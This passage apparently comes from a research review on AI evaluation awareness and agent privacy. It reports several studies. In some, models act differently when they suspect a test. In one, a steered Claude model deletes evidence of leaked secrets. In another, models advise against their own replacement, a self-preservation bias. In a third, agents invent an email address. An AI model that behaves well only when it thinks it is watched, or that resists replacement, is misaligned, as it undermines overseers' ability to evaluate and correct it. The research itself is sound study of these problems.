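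That helps, but a direction learned from matched pairs can still respond to formal writing in new prompts. The comparison with random directions doesn't rule this out, since a detector of formal writing would also beat a random direction. Nemotron's results are a further reason for doubt. At the last token of the prompt, its probe worked only in the earliest layers, which have done little processing of the text. When the researchers averaged over all tokens instead, the middle layers separated the prompts the wrong way round, with an AUROC of about 0.3. The probe tended to score benchmark prompts as more like ordinary use, which is hard to interpret as a belief that they were tests.

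*Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (Singh and Chaudhary, 2026) examined which clues models use to recognise tests. Six models, ranging in size from 1 billion parameters to Microsoft's Phi-3 Medium, were asked to classify prompts as tests or real use and explain their reasoning. Another model sorted the explanations. In models with fewer than 5 billion parameters, over 90% of the reasons concerned the format of the task or artificial details such as invented website names. In the largest models, this fell to about 60%, while about 35% of the reasons involved recognising a known benchmark or working out the prompt's purpose.

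Since a model's explanation may not be its real reason, Singh and Chaudhary also estimated how much each token of a prompt contributed to the classification. In Phi-3 Mini, the most influential 5% of tokens accounted for about 70% of the total contribution. In Phi-3 Medium, the top 5% accounted for about 45%, so the larger model drew on more of the prompt.

The objection about format is therefore mostly right for very small models and partly right for larger ones. Most of the models Heidari and colleagues tested are larger than any in this study, so they may well use context too, but nobody has shown how much the success of Heidari and colleagues' probes depends on context. Singh and Chaudhary also asked their models to decide whether each prompt was a test, so their results are weak evidence of what a model concludes when it isn't asked.

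Format and belief can also overlap. A model might infer from multiple-choice options that it is in a test, much as a student infers from a silent hall with numbered desks that there is an exam. Developers care whether the model then behaves differently, and they cannot learn that from a probe.

Singh and Chaudhary then tried to change the models' verdicts on 200 prompts that the models had confidently classified as tests. Steering alone changed 27% of the verdicts on average, rewriting the prompts to look less like tests changed 48%, and doing both changed 71%. If the two methods had worked independently, the combination would have changed about 62%, so they seem to complement each other a little. Steering changed 16% to 24% of verdicts in the three smallest models and about 40% in the two largest.

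These are changes in what a model answers when asked about the prompt. The steering direction came from activations recorded just after a model chose its answer, so steering may have changed the answer and little else. The experiment did not measure whether the steered models behaved as they would in ordinary use.

### Steering a model that suspects a test

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (September 2025) reports a more direct attempt. The researchers looked for directions in the model's activations associated with tests or fake material. One was the difference between the model's activations on a statement that the assistant is talking with a user and on a statement that it is being tested. They then steered the model away from these directions during scenarios designed to tempt it into misconduct.

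| Scenarios | Mentioned a test, before steering | Misconduct, before | Misconduct, after | Misconduct by the older Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Varied temptations (100 prompts) | over 80% | 0% | at most 8–9% | about 11% |
| Sabotage of research (50 prompts) | 100% | 0% | a few percent | over 40% |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% | not given |

On the varied temptations, every steering direction the researchers used made the model mention tests less often. Most directions produced misconduct in 0% to 5% of responses, and the highest rate was 8% to 9%. Ten random directions of the same strength reduced the mentions less and produced no misconduct, so disturbing the model does not by itself explain the effect.

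In one scenario, the assistant had leaked company secrets and could delete the evidence before an inspection. Without steering, it refused and never mentioned a test, but with steering it deleted the files. Anthropic takes this as a hint that unspoken recognition of a test had contributed to the refusal. But the steered model also deleted the files without reasoning about whether it should, so the steering may have impaired its judgement in general. The steering direction may also have combined recognition of tests with something closer to ethics. Anthropic considers this less likely, because the sentences and features it used did not refer to good or bad behaviour.

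Evidence from unsteered responses avoids some of these problems. Anthropic had an earlier version of the model respond to each of the 100 prompts ten times. Among the responses that did not mention a test, four internal features associated with tests and suspicious content predicted misconduct only slightly better than chance. Steering had a larger effect on this earlier version, in some cases raising its misconduct above that of Claude Sonnet 4.

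Anthropic concludes that Claude Sonnet 4.5's good behaviour depends partly on recognising tests, which seems fair. The dependence appears to be only partial, because the model still behaved well in more than 90% of cases under the most effective steering. It could be greater than this suggests if the steering left some recognition in place. The recognition also need not involve a plan to deceive, since, as Anthropic points out, noticing a test might just remind a model of its principles.

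Later models still notice when they are being tested. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned tests significantly more often than earlier models did, and that its internal states largely distinguished tests from real use. According to Anthropic, the effects on behaviour have been modest so far.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 adds examples of recognition that the model did not put into words. The researchers applied the method described earlier, which turns activations into written (and sometimes mistaken) descriptions, to an early version of the model. In one simulated conversation that spanned many months, a user became heavily dependent on the model, which kept directing the user towards friends and a therapist. Nobody had mentioned grading, but the descriptions included the label "reward-model scoring example" for the conversation. Much later,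 the model briefly considered in its reasoning whether the conversation was a role-play or a test.

The model did not always behave well when it seemed to recognise a test. In other cases, the descriptions suggested that it thought its surroundings were fake and that someone was testing whether it would refuse a request, but it complied anyway. The researchers mainly examined conversations that their monitoring had flagged as concerning, so these examples don't show how common either pattern is.

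A model can also wrongly conclude that it is being tested, and may then do real damage because it thinks nothing is at stake. Anthropic now tests for this by convincing models that they are in a simulation and checking whether they take dangerous actions. Claude Mythos 5.1 was significantly less likely to cause harm in these scenarios than its predecessor, Mythos 5. Developers therefore have reason to want models to behave the same way whether or not they think they are being tested, as well as to stop them from thinking so.

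### When there is little to suppress

Suppression is much harder to demonstrate in a model that rarely mentions tests. In *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026) gave 23 models the test scores of an AI system in use and of a slightly better replacement, and asked whether to switch. Each model answered twice using the same scores, once in the role of the existing system and once in the role of the replacement. The self-preservation rate is the share of scenarios in which a model advised against switching as the existing system but in favour of it as the replacement. The rate exceeded 40% in 13 of the models.

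Some reasoning traces contained remarks such as "Maybe the test is a trick". If such suspicions made models behave better, the true rate of misbehavior would be higher than the measured rate, and suppressing the suspicions should raise the measured rate. The researchers steered two models to be less suspicious, and also steered each to be more suspicious. They counted mentions of a test by searching for phrases such as "being evaluated".

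| Model | Steering | Self-preservation rate | Outputs that mention a test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 49B | None | 56.7% | 0.8% |
| Nemotron 49B | Away from awareness | 56.2% | 0.7% |
| Nemotron 49B | Towards awareness | 39.9% | 5.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | None | 33.2% | 1.0% |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | Away from awareness | 22.4% | 0.6% |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | Towards awareness | 27.0% | 1.3% |

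The Qwen results are too noisy to interpret, since the model's rate had a standard deviation of about 15 points between runs. Suppression changed almost nothing for Nemotron. Migliarini and colleagues take this as a sign that the bias is real and that awareness of the test did not distort their measurements.

This is a weak test of whether suppression changes behavior, because the starting rate was so low. Only 0.8% of Nemotron's outputs mentioned a test, and each scenario needs two outputs, so at most 1.6% of scenarios contained a mention. Even if steering had removed every mention and reversed the result each time, the self-preservation rate would have moved by at most 1.6 points, and its standard deviation between runs without steering was already 1.2 points. Suppression had far more room to make a difference in Claude Sonnet 4.5's scenarios, where over 80% of responses mentioned a test.

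Nemotron may also recognise tests without mentioning them. If so, the researchers cannot use the fall in mentions from 0.8% to 0.7% to check whether their steering removed that recognition. The unchanged self-preservation rate could mean that the model had no suspicions to suppress, that the steering failed to suppress them, or that the suspicions did not affect this decision.

Steering Nemotron towards awareness lowered the self-preservation rate by about 17 points. Mentions rose only to 5.2%, enough to affect at most 10.4% of scenarios, so they can't account for the whole change. Either the steering also made the model recognise tests without saying so, or it altered the model's decisions in some other way. Comparing this with steering in random directions would help to distinguish the two explanations.

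Heidari and colleagues found the same asymmetry in what models write. Steering three of their models towards the test side raised the average grade by about 0.2, 0.7 and 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 3. Steering the other way did not consistently lower the grade, because it was already close to zero.

The models that mentioned tests most often would have been better subjects, but Migliarini and colleagues could not steer them. Claude Haiku 4.5 mentioned a test in 9.4% of its outputs and DeepSeek-R1 in 4.1%. (The paper's discussion gives Haiku's awareness as 42.6%, but according to its own table that is how often the model mentioned a conflict of interest or its own bias.)

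Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) stress in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* that a model that doesn't mention being tested may still have concluded that it is. They cite figures on two versions of Claude Opus from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models.

| Model | Identified a test when asked afterwards | Mentioned a test unasked |
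|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 12.5% | 11.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 45.5% | 2.3% |

The newer model mentioned tests unprompted about a fifth as often as the older one, although it was much better at identifying them when asked afterwards. Asking is also an imperfect measure, since the question itself may prompt the inference. But a developer who steered a model and saw its unprompted mentions of tests fall from 11% to 2% would have only the same kind of evidence as the last column, and could not tell whether the model had stopped concluding that it was being tested or had only stopped writing that down.

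## Does withholding information work better than suppressing conclusions?

A developer who suppresses a conclusion has to test whether the model still holds it, and those tests are unreliable. Withholding the evidence avoids this problem. If the dinner assistant never receives Anna's three emails, it can't combine them, and nobody has to probe its activations to check. This is data minimisation applied to an agent, and it requires deciding what the task needs before the agent starts work.

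### A filter in front of the agent

*AirGapAgent* (Bagdasarian, Kairouz and colleagues, 2024) divides an assistant's work between two language models. The first, the minimiser, reads the task and the user's whole profile and picks out the fields the task needs. The second sees only those fields and talks to the outside party, such as a restaurant. Because the minimiser never reads the outside party's questions, the outside party can't get it to release more.

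The test used invented profiles and eight errands, a setup that Green and colleagues later rebuilt for their study of reasoning traces. Utility is the share of appropriate questions that the agent answered correctly, and privacy is the share of inappropriate questions for which it did not reveal the requested field. Some questions included a trick, such as a claim that aliens had invaded and would attack Earth unless the agent revealed the user's age. These are the results for Google's Gemini Ultra.

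| What the agent sees | Utility, plain questions | Privacy, plain questions | Utility, trick questions | Privacy, trick questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole profile | 92% | 89% | 98% | 33% |
| Chosen fields only | 84% | 97% | 90% | 93% |

The filter reduced utility by about 8 points and made the tricks almost useless. The models are from 2024, and the alien story might not work on current ones. Gemini Ultra also generated the labels for which fields were appropriate, which probably inflated the results for a minimiser built on the same model.

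The filter worked much less well when the task was vague. When the minimiser was told only that the user wanted a recommendation, and not that it was for a film to watch that evening, privacy for that errand fell from 96% to 50%. The average over all eight errands fell from 97% to 69%. *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems* (2026) uses the term "semantic boundary problem" for the difficulty of working out which data a task requires when the user has described it only in ordinary language.

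Withholding a field also doesn't stop the agent from guessing it. As Bagdasarian and colleagues point out, an email address containing a first name and surname suggests the user's gender and ethnicity. In the trick tests, the minimiser always withheld whether the user had a pet when the errand didn't require it, yet the agent gave the expected refusal to only 30% of open-ended questions about pets. The other answers may have been guesses or refusals in different words.

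Newer filters handle messier material than a list of fields. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MINIM*, deal with agents that run on a remote server and receive everything on the user's screen, such as a notification with a login code that appears while the agent is answering an email. A small model on the user's own device gives each element of the screen two scores from 0 to 10, one for how sensitive it is and one for how necessary it is to the task. It removes unnecessary elements, replaces necessary but sensitive ones with placeholders, and passes on the rest. During training, an error in the necessity score counts

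1 + λ · (sensitivity/10) · (1 − necessity/10)

times as much as it otherwise would. With λ = 1, misjudging the login code (sensitivity 10, necessity 0) therefore counts twice as much as misjudging a harmless button. Yu and colleagues report that this substantially reduced the sensitive and irrelevant material sent to the server while keeping the buttons and text the task depended on. But the sensitivity score belongs to a single element. Anna's question about cheese would look harmless on its own, and a filter that thought it relevant to a dinner would let it through.

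*ToolMinimize* (2026) describes a filter that works later, on the data an agent sends to its tools. The filter can use a language model to judge whether each personal detail is essential, then remove those that aren't. But it has to find the details first, and simple pattern matching found only 43.5% of one kind of item. Adding software that recognises names raised this to 73.9%.

The test by Huang and colleagues allows a rough comparison between withholding and suppression. They ran every case twice, once with three sensitive records among the user's 30 and once without them, and counted only the excess in the first run as leakage. Perfect withholding would therefore score zero. Telling GPT-6.1 Sol not to overshare left leakage at about 25%, while the share of replies that met every stated requirement barely changed, from 95.1% to 94.8%. Withholding would score much better on this test,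 but only because the researchers had added the three records themselves and knew which ones to remove. It would also stop the assistant from quietly arranging things the user might want, such as fully cooked food.

### Data within the agent's reach

Filtering out information achieves little if the agent can get it elsewhere. In *GapLeak*, Cheong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave web agents a short summary of what they needed to fill in a form, for example to return a purchase. The agents could also access the user's other records, such as order history and payment details. The form then required something the summary lacked, and notes beside the optional fields suggested that extra information would be helpful. The study covered six main models, three agent programs and four kinds of task.

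The agents completed 41.1% of the tasks, but only 10.3% of attempts were both complete and free of unnecessary personal information. An instruction that listed the permitted sources and told the agent to leave other fields blank raised that share to 23.3% but lowered overall completion to 29.8%.

The instruction worked better than the paper's introduction suggests. With it, 29.8% of attempts completed the task and 23.3% did so without a disclosure, so 22% of completed tasks included one. The introduction puts this figure at 77%, but that is the share of all attempts that either failed or included a disclosure. Without the instruction, 75% to 80% of completed tasks included a disclosure, depending on which of the paper's two figures for task completion, 41.1% or 52.8%, is right. Depending on the same figure, the instruction lowered task completion by 11 or 23 percentage points.

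Agents behaved much better when the summary was sufficient. With a complete summary and a form that didn't encourage oversharing, they succeeded 83.3% of the time and disclosed nothing unnecessary, even though they could still access the other records. When too much information was withheld in the job application, three models made up an email address in every run instead of looking for the real one.

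Cheong and colleagues propose a check just before the form is submitted. A separate model compares each optional field with the summary and clears anything that doesn't come from the summary. In tests with three models, the average score for disclosures about the user fell from 32.4% to 1.2%, and the score for disclosures about other people, who are in Anna's position, fell from 43.9% to 1.4%. Task completion stayed at 65% because the check never alters required fields. For the same reason, it didn't remove the private details that GPT-5.4 sometimes put in those fields.

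This check, like others on outgoing messages, happens after the agent has read the records and perhaps acted on what they imply. A person who approves the form at the end is just as late. To fully withhold the inbox, a developer would have to run the booking agent without access to it.

### What the necessary facts imply

Even a perfect filter has to pass on the facts the task needs, and the agent can combine them with what it knows about the world. Statisticians faced a similar problem with databases. In 1977 Tore Dalenius proposed that a statistical database should reveal nothing about a person that one couldn't learn without it. In 2006 the computer scientist Cynthia Dwork proved that no useful database can meet this standard when its readers may have other sources of information.

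In Dwork's example, a person's exact height is private, and a database gives the average height of women of different nationalities. Someone has heard that the American radio presenter Terry Gross is two inches shorter than the average Lithuanian woman. The hint alone doesn't reveal Gross's height, but anyone who also has the database can work it out, whether or not the database includes her own record.

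The general proof follows the same pattern. If a database is useful, its readers learn something from it that they didn't know. An adversary could hold a secret encoded with that knowledge as the key, which they could read only with the database. The two emails in which Anna's friends used a colour code worked this way.

Dwork offered a weaker promise instead, called differential privacy. As Lahjouji and Colaco summarise it, the distribution of a procedure's outputs must barely change when someone adds or removes one record. For any possible output o,

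P(M(D) = o) ≤ e^ε · P(M(D′) = o)

Here D and D′ are two databases that differ in one person's record, M is the procedure, which adds random noise to its results, and ε (epsilon) sets how strict the promise is. With ε = 0.1, an output that has a 20% chance of appearing without Gross's record has at most about a 22% chance with it. Gross therefore risks very little by taking part. But the average height of Lithuanian women hardly depends on any one record, so M can report it almost exactly, and the person with the hint can still work out Gross's height.

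Differential privacy thus limits what others learn from a person's own record, but not what they infer about that person from general facts. Inferential side effects usually depend on such facts. A model can learn from thousands of strangers that women who give up wine and ask about pasteurised cheese are often pregnant. Even if developers trained it with differential privacy and left Anna out of the training data, it would still draw the same conclusion from her emails.

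Applying the promise to the inbox wouldn't help much either, because enough noise to hide any single email would also hide Anna's request for no raw fish. The privacy losses also add up. If each answer drawn from the inbox has an ε of 0.5, twenty answers have a combined ε of up to 10, which allows probabilities to differ by a factor of about 22,000. Lahjouji and Colaco list tracking these losses across an agent's whole session as an open problem.

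In the dinner example, Anna's two requests alone raised the estimated chance of pregnancy from 10% to 40%, and the rest of the inbox raised it to 90%. Data minimisation, which withholds the rest of the inbox, prevents only the increase from 40% to 90%.

Sometimes the facts an agent needs for its task are enough for it to draw an unwanted inference. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) considers a borrower who gives a lender her name and address, from which its agent infers that she is a woman in a small town. The book argues that such an inference is unlawful if the borrower was not told of its purpose, though this position is so far untested. One remedy it suggests is removing the fields the inference comes from, but a lender can hardly do without a borrower's name and address.

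Removing the obvious source also achieves little when the evidence is widely spread, as it can be for the wealth of the users invented by Priyanshu and colleagues. *GraphProfiler* (2026) reports an experiment on people's online comments in which researchers deleted the files a model had cited as evidence for an attribute and then asked the model again. Accuracy fell, but it fell less for age and sex in long, real histories than for some attributes in synthetic ones, probably because other comments contained substitute clues.

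### Harmless answers that add up

Companies often keep different data in different systems. Dividing that data among several agents limits what each one knows, but another agent that questions them all may still infer something sensitive by combining their answers. Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal (2025) tested this in *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts*, giving each agent one table. In a health example, one table linked customer numbers to names, another linked those numbers to purchases, and a third contained insurance claims. No single table was sensitive, but together they showed that a customer named John, who had no diagnosed heart condition, had bought a blood pressure monitor and a cholesterol test and was apparently worried about his heart.

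The 119 scenarios included both sensitive conclusions like this one and harmless ones that also required several agents' answers. The defences varied in what the agents considered before answering:

- **Plain reasoning:** only their own table
- **List and history:** also a list of sensitive combinations and the questions asked so far
- **Guessing intent:** also an estimate of what the questioner already knows and wants
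- **Repeated votes:** several votes by the same agent, any of which can block the answer
- **Joint votes:** votes by all the agents after they share their histories, with the same right to block

In each table cell, the first figure is how often the questioner recovered the sensitive fact, and the second is how often it reached the harmless conclusion.

| Defence | Qwen3-32B | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 |
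|---|---|---|---|
| Plain reasoning | 69% / 69% | 66% / 66% | 30% / 64% |
| List and history | 70% / 64% | 61% / 74% | 8% / 64% |
| Guessing intent | 11% / 57% | 3% / 53% | 6% / 62% |
| Repeated votes | 3% / 57% | 7% / 61% | 19% / 66% |
| Joint votes | 14% / 70% | 10% / 69.7% | 12% / 66% |

With plain reasoning, Qwen and Gemini revealed sensitive and harmless conclusions equally often, so they weren't distinguishing between the two. Guessing intent fixed most of this but lowered both models' scores on the harmless tasks by about 12 to 13 points. Joint votes avoided that drop. Patil and colleagues conclude that joint votes offer the best balance. This holds for Gemini but not for GPT-5, where the simple list and history did slightly better. Even the best combination of model and defence allowed the harmless conclusion and blocked its sensitive counterpart in only 61.8% of pairs.

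The researchers gave the questioner a correct plan for whom to ask and what to ask for, so the figures are close to an upper bound on what it could recover. An agent that had to make its own plan would probably recover less. But the questioner was always Qwen3-32B, which also failed about a third of the harmless tasks, so a stronger model might recover more.

All the defences beyond plain reasoning also relied on the list of sensitive combinations, so somebody had to identify those combinations in advance. And to recognise that an answer would let the questioner reach a dangerous conclusion, a defending agent has to work out roughly what that conclusion is.

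The questioner in these tests was trying to find the secret. A booking agent might infer by accident that Anna is pregnant if a calendar agent mentioned her scan, a mail agent mentioned her question about cheese, and a restaurant agent mentioned her request for no wine. The information penalty for chains of agents missed a similar case because it applied to each agent's output separately.

### Asking an agent to forget

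A user can still ask an agent to delete information that wasn't withheld at the start. In *Can Agents Forget When Asked?*, Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this with 50 long invented conversations containing 135 requests to forget something. Each conversation had a second version with small talk in place of the requests, to check that the system had remembered the fact in the first place. They tested six memory systems, as well as models that kept the whole conversation in context.

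No system fully satisfied more than two of the 135 requests (1.5%). This standard is very strict, because a single wrong answer was enough to fail, even on a trick question or a question about an unrelated fact that the system should have kept. On direct questions about the forgotten fact, success ranged from 7% to 54%.

Much of the failure comes from stored copies. A memory system may keep the same fact in the original messages, in a list of extracted facts and in a compressed summary, so deleting one copy leaves the others. SimpleMem condenses each stretch of conversation into notes once and never edits them. LightMem updates its memory only offline, which is too late for a request made during the conversation. The simplest system stored the request to forget as another message. Xie and colleagues tested the systems by asking questions and did not search the stores, so they have no separate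 count of facts that survived in summaries or notes.

Systems that did delete facts often deleted the wrong ones. With OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, LangMem correctly forgot 38% of the time but kept only 20% of the unrelated facts, losing details such as the user's street address. With a DeepSeek model, it correctly forgot 41% of the time and kept 74% of the unrelated facts. Requests to replace a fact usually seemed to work with these two models, but the trick questions still drew out the old value at least 69% of the time.

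Thirteen requests concerned conclusions that the user had never stated. In one, the user asked the agent to delete its inference about how long they had lived at their current address, which followed from the address and the date of the move. A system could pass by deleting those facts or by keeping them without drawing the conclusion, so a pass does not show that the system can no longer draw it. Thirteen requests are also too few to compare reliably with the other types.

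Models that kept the whole conversation could only follow the instruction to act as if they had forgotten. With GPT-5.6 Luna, this approach had the highest overall score, and with the DeepSeek model it was statistically level with the best memory system. Suppression did about as well as deletion on this test because the automatic deletion was poor. The test deliberately excluded developers removing records directly from the memory store, so it provides little evidence about how well that works.

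### The remedies by stage

The table compares these options with the ones discussed earlier. Most act on one stage of a conclusion, and they differ in what the designer has to know before the agent starts.

| Remedy | Stage it acts on | What the designer must know in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Filter the training data | Available | Which subject the model should never learn |
| Pass on only the necessary fields | Available | What the task needs |
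| Delete facts from memory | Available | Where every copy is, and which other facts imply it |
| Have agents refuse risky combinations | Available (to the questioner) | Which combinations are sensitive |
| Censor or erase an attribute | Formed | The attribute, with labelled examples |
| Tell the model not to mention something | Stated | The subject to avoid |
| Check outgoing messages | Stated | What the recipient may have |
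| Ask a blinded copy | Used | How to put the question without the clues |

Passing on only the necessary fields has a large advantage over most of the other methods because the designer doesn't have to foresee the conclusions an agent might draw. A filter that passes on only the date, the headcount, the budget and the guests' requests also withholds Anna's debts, her plan to resign and her quarrel with her sister, although nobody thought to list them. Withholding is clearly the better choice for a narrow task like this one, and an instruction or a check on outgoing messages can deal with anything the agent could still infer from the necessary facts.

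The advantage of withholding information shrinks as tasks become broader. If an assistant's job is to look after the user's guests, nobody can say in advance which emails it will need. Withholding also blocks conclusions that people would want. An assistant that sees the question about painkillers but not the earlier messages has no reason to ask whether the user is all right.

When a filter withholds too much, the mistake is at least easier to notice than a hidden conclusion. In the design by Bagdasarian and colleagues, an agent that lacks a field can ask the user to release it, and the user decides before the agent sees it. Developers would still have to make sure the agent asks, because the three models in the job application test invented an email address instead.
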